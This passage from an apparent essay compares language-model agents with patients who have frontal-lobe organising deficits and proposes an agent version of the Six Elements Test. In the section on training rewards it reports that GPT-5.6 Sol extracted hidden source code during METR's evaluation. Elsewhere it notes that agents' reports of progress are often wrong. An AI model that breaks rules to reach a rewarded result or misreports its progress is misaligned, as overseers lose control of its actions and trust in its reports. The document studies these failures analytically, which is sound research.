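Researchers have also compared language models with people who have conditions other than frontal damage, such as dementia and aphasia. According to ScienceAlert's *Scientists Tested AI For Cognitive Decline. The Results Were a Shock*, Dayan and colleagues gave five models a screening test for dementia in a 2025 study. ChatGPT 4 and Claude scored 25, and Gemini scored 16, a score that would suggest severe impairment in a person. Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Mirror a Human Brain Disorder* reports that researchers at the University of Tokyo see a parallel between chatbots and people with aphasia, some of whom speak fluently but make little sense.

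These diagnoses conflict. Tian and colleagues chose prefrontal patients because their language and knowledge survive, whereas the Tokyo group chose aphasia because fluent output can be unreliable. If the same kind of system can resemble both kinds of patient, both resemblances are probably too loose to explain much. A useful comparison has to predict something the rival diagnoses don't, such as which prompts will help.

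In *LLMs are not like you and me*, Marcus rejects any likeness between language models and people. He describes an output that had Clinton and Reagan in the Oval Office together for seven years, and argues that a system with a proper model of the world would have caught the mistake. This is an objection to the "know" in "know but not do", since a frontal patient with intact knowledge would be unlikely to make that mistake. But it is only one output, and we can learn little from it about how an agent organises a job it does understand.

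### The comparison feature by feature

| Feature | Patients | Language model agents | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tests | Two of the three 1991 patients did well on various frontal tests | Results depend on the model and the format | Partial |
| Typical error | Staying too long on one task and leaving others undone | Sometimes the same, but also stopping early and acting when nothing is due | Partial |
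| Knowledge of the rules | Kept, in the 1991 patients | Usually kept while the rules are in the context window | Close |
| Prompts that name no task | Tones brought ten patients close to normal | Regular prompts more than doubled wrong actions | Poor |
| Awareness of error | LG could say where he should have gone | Reports of progress are often wrong | Unclear |
| Stability over time | Often lasts for years | Changes with the next model | Poor |

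The row on reminders is weaker evidence against the comparison than it looks, because PM-Bench did not closely reproduce the Hotel Task. Its regular prompts could list sources of information worth checking, so they were not free of content. The general instructions also told the agents they were allowed to act when unsure, which may have encouraged some of the wrong actions.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) reports tests of three models on more than 8,000 prompts that combined a formatting rule with a separate problem. Having to solve the problem lowered compliance with the rule by 2% to 21%. Compliance fell most for requirements at the end of the answer, such as a closing phrase, and hardly at all for rules to avoid something. The drop for closing phrases fits the 1991 account, since a closing phrase is a delayed intention of sorts. The result for prohibitions fits less well,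 because many rules of the Multiple Errands Test are prohibitions, and patients break them.

Awareness is hard to compare because the evidence is mostly what the patient or the model reports. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates behaviour from internal representations and mechanisms, and treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence. For example, an agent that writes "I lost track of the other files" may only be producing a plausible apology.

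### Differences between agents and patients

Unlike a patient such as EVR, an agent has no lesion and no healthy past, so we cannot infer what a damaged part did by comparing the agent's performance before and after the damage. One reply is to create the missing comparison by damaging a model on purpose. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) did this and obtained all seven kinds of response that clinicians record when people with aphasia name pictures. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) defends the method by arguing that a mismatch would also be informative. If damage to a component caused errors unlike any patient's, that component would probably not process language as the brain does.

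Both works concern language, however. To apply the method to strategy application disorder, researchers would have to find damage that impaired an agent's switching between tasks but spared its work on each one. Even then, they would have explained a damaged model, not the undamaged ones that people use. A more modest reply is that a pattern of performance can be worth describing whatever its origin. Psychologists also study people who injured their frontal lobes in childhood and so have no record of healthy adult performance.

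The second difference is in how patients and agents access their instructions. Both can fail to follow instructions that are available to them. The 1991 patients had severe difficulty even with the rules on a card in front of them, and an agent's instructions usually stay in its context window, which seems to rule out forgetting. But a patient has to look at the card and may never do so, whereas the model's calculation at each step can draw on the whole window. If the model breaks a rule in the window, the rule was among the inputs but had too little effect on the output, which is a different fault and may need a different remedy.

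Agents also improve from one generation to the next. *Goal Management Training for rehabilitation of executive functions* (Krasny-Pacini, Chevignard and Evans, 2014) calls disorganisation one of the most common and persistent consequences of brain injury. Patients can improve with training, but *Rehabilitation of Executive Functioning in Patients with Frontal Lobe Brain Damage* (Levine, Schweizer and colleagues, 2011), a report on goal training, noted that solid evidence for such treatments was lacking. A recovering patient is still the same person, whereas a new model is a different system, so the comparison could hold for one version and fail for the next. The trend could help to choose between explanations. If organisation improves in step with general ability, as resistance to goal drift seems to have done, a general weakness is the simpler account. If models became much better at every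 separate task and still left half of their tasks untouched, a specific deficit would be more plausible.

Training rewards are the most serious rival explanation for why agents break rules. Developers often reward a model for results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. A model trained this way may learn to get the result and ignore an instruction that gets in the way, whereas nobody trained the patients to break rules. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code during METR's evaluation, it did not seem to have lost track of its goal. The best reply is that the two explanations can be tested against each other. If rewards are the cause, agents should break rules more often when doing so helps them get the result. If the cause is a lost intention, agents should also break rules when they gain nothing by it, and a prompt to think about the goal should make this less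 frequent.

### Measuring what an agent does not use

A broken or neglected task may also reflect ability that the agent has and does not apply. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this with simulated toy blocks. They first tested each skill alone, such as estimating a block's height from noisy measurements. From those results they simulated how well the model would do on a larger job if it used its skills fully. They then compared this prediction with what it did:

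goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (predicted score − random score)

Suppose a model builds a tower 16 centimetres high, where random choices would give 15 and its performance on each separate skill predicts 17. Its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieved half of the predicted improvement over random choices. The prediction already includes the model's errors on each skill, so ordinary slips don't count as a failure to pursue the goal.

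Most of the eight models scored below 1, although no task involved more than five blocks. All of them measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task, and encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat. The models date from 2025 or earlier. They also made the opposite error from the patients, leaving a subtask too soon. But a comparison with strategy application disorder needs this method of predicting performance on the whole task from performance on its parts.

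### A proposed Six Elements Test for agents

The following design is an original proposal and not a published test. It has no results yet, and its numbers are only suggestions.

The agent gets six files: two of sums, two of things to name from short descriptions, and two of sentences to correct. Each file holds more items than the agent can finish. The agent has 120 actions rather than a time limit, which would mostly measure the speed of the computer. Opening a file uses one action, as does answering an item. Points are awarded as in the example with Anna and Ben (5 for each of the first ten items in a file, then 1). As in the original test, the agent may not go directly from one file to another of the same kind. The instructions explain the points but don't recommend a strategy, and the whole record fits easily in the context window.

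An agent that divides its actions equally and makes no mistakes scores 354. One that opens only three files scores 237, and one that never leaves the first file scores 159. Accuracy matters much less, since getting 1% of the items wrong would lower the top score by only about four points.

Before the main test, the agent does each kind of task alone for all 120 actions and has to get at least 95% right. This shows that it can do the work and that its accuracy survives a long, repetitive record. It then takes the test many times, with fresh items, in four conditions:

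| Condition | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Self-directed | Nothing; the agent decides when to switch |
| Cued | Opens the next file after every 20 actions |
| Content-free alerts | Shows "Think about your overall goal" at six random moments |
| Neutral interruptions | Shows an irrelevant notice at six random moments |

The neutral notices do the job of the visual stimulus that failed to help LG. They show whether any interruption is enough. The main measure compares the first two conditions:

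organising loss = (cued score − self-directed score) ÷ cued score

An agent that scores 350 points when cued and 235 without cues has an organising loss of 33%. The researchers would also record the files it opened, its longest stay in one file and the number of forbidden switches it made.

Afterwards the agent has to recite the rules. Researchers, unlike clinicians, can copy a run at the moment the agent overstays and question the copy without disturbing the original. They should ask what the rules are, not why the agent broke them. Bei and colleagues describe four stages in prospective memory: forming an intention, retaining it, initiating the action and carrying it out. Reciting the rules tests retention, while the number of files opened mostly reflects initiation. A further version could make forbidden switches beneficial in only some runs, to detect the effect of training rewards.

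To be compared with agents, people need to take the same test through the same text interface, with their earlier actions visible. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in an Open-Ended Task* (2026) shows that a direct comparison is feasible, and *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) uses a shopping task that people plan entirely in conversation. The best comparison would include both patients with strategy application disorder and healthy adults. Repeated runs of one model resemble repeated tests of one patient, so a claim about agents in general would require testing many different models.

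| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Large organising loss, rules recited correctly, and alerts help but neutral notices do not | The agent resembles the 1991 patients |
| Equally poor scores when cued | Accumulated errors or a long record, not poor organisation |
| No organising loss | No such disorder in this agent |
| Rules missing from the recital | Lost instructions |
| Alerts fail, but stating the best strategy helps | The agent never had the strategy |
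| Alerts make it switch too early or too often | Poor judgement about when to act |
| Forbidden switches mainly when they pay | Training rewards |
| Healthy people overstay as much as the agent | A fault in the test |

The first row would confirm only the behavioural half of the argument in *Beyond Scaling*. To test the other half, researchers could take an agent with a large organising loss, give one copy an external scheduler and train another on different multi-part jobs. If the trained copy matched the one with the scheduler, including on unfamiliar tasks, the agent would not have needed a separate executive layer.
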